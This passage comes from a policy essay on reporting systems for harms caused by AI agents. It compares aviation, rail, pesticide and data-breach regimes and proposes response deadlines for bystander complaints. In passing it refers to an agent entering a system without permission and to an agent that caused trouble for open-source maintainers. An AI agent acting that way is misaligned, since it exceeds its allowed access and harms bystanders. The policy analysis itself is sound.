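Other industries have had decades to work out who should receive reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing those responsible, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to someone who can fine them.

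This conflict mostly concerns people who report themselves. A pilot who admits a mistake may need protection from punishment, but a pedestrian who reports someone else's robot has done nothing wrong. Bystanders' reports are therefore better suited to a regulator with the power to punish. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators has made products safer, and suggest that it works especially well when regulators can act on the reports. Operators could confess to a separate system used only for learning. A regulator may, however, avoid asking for reports that would make it look ineffective.

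Aviation has a widely admired system for people to report their own mistakes. NASA has run it since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA does not regulate airlines. It removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish people. The American rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

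The technology companies behind SAFE, which is also modelled on NASA's system, could have the same difficulty. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A confidential system might still work among companies that trust one another, but the rail example shows that copying NASA's design is not enough.

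The evidence for mandatory reporting is better, though mostly for serious harms. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The details of such laws matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. Similarly, when NHTSA's requirements for documents about safety defects were vague, car manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety.

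These examples suggest that a law on AI agents should define reportable incidents by facts that are hard to dispute. "An agent entered a system without permission" would be a better trigger than "an agent caused significant harm", because a company can argue about what is significant. Also, most safety incidents cause no serious harm. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A system that accepts only reports of disasters will therefore miss most of the warnings, though staff may be unable to read all the reports if it accepts everything.

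Pesticide reporting in the United States offers a partial solution. Pesticides can harm farm workers, neighbours and consumers, so authorities collect reports through poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies. This lets victims report to someone they would have contacted anyway. Bystanders could likewise report an AI agent to an email provider, a bank or the police, who would pass the case on. But this works only if the organisations record cases in compatible ways. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

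Confidentiality can protect either the person who reports or the company they report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Bystanders may also need their names kept from an operator who might retaliate. They have much less reason to want the outcome kept secret. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to hide product defects. A regulator could withhold the bystander's name but publish the company's name, the type of harm and what the company did about it.

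### Whether the recipient should have to answer

The deadlines in these laws apply to companies' reports to the government. A European company may have two days to report an incident, but Article 85 sets no deadline for the authority to answer a complaint about that company. A deadline for answering bystanders would fill this gap. For example, a platform or vendor might have two weeks to say whether it had found the agent and what action it had taken, or why it had taken none.

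The most practical reason for a deadline is that evidence disappears. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, a complaint that nobody opens for five weeks may be impossible to investigate. A deadline would also let complainants tell a refusal from a message that bounced or went to spam. They could show a written refusal to a regulator, a court or a journalist.

People with lawyers can already get quick answers. Waymo replied to the Austin school district's first letter within a week. The district did not like the reply, but could respond and tell the regulator exactly what Waymo had claimed. A pedestrian with a cut eyelid is much less likely to get such a reply.

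But a duty to answer everyone would reward people who send the most complaints. If Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman had needed 15 minutes to answer each of the 14,598 complaints that one person sent in a quarter, the answers would have taken about 3,650 hours, or the full working time of seven people for that quarter. AI tools can now write such complaints at almost no cost, so a company could overwhelm a competitor with them. Overworked staff would probably send everyone the same empty reply.

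These are good arguments against requiring an answer to every message, but not against requiring one for every case. In the same quarter, three people filed all but 122 of the ombudsman's 16,649 complaints. If each of the three had been repeating a single grievance, staff could have answered every case with 125 replies, in about 31 hours. They would still have had to check the repeats for new information, though software could help with that.

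A law could also base the recipient's duties on the evidence in the report. If a report included a link, an exact message or a time, the law could require the recipient to preserve the relevant logs, which takes little effort and can be automated. A person would then have to review the case and answer it, with a shorter deadline for threats or injuries than for unwanted advertising. If the investigation ran past the deadline, the recipient could send a preliminary answer and correct it later. California already lets developers amend their own incident reports.

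The duty would also have to fall on someone the public can find, because a deadline has no effect on an anonymous operator who has not received the complaint or does not intend to answer it. For agents like MJ Rathbun, the duty would have to apply to the platform that hosts their posts and the vendors that supply their models. Small platforms run by volunteers would need an exemption or more time. Otherwise, Matplotlib's maintainers could have to answer complaints about an agent that had caused them trouble.
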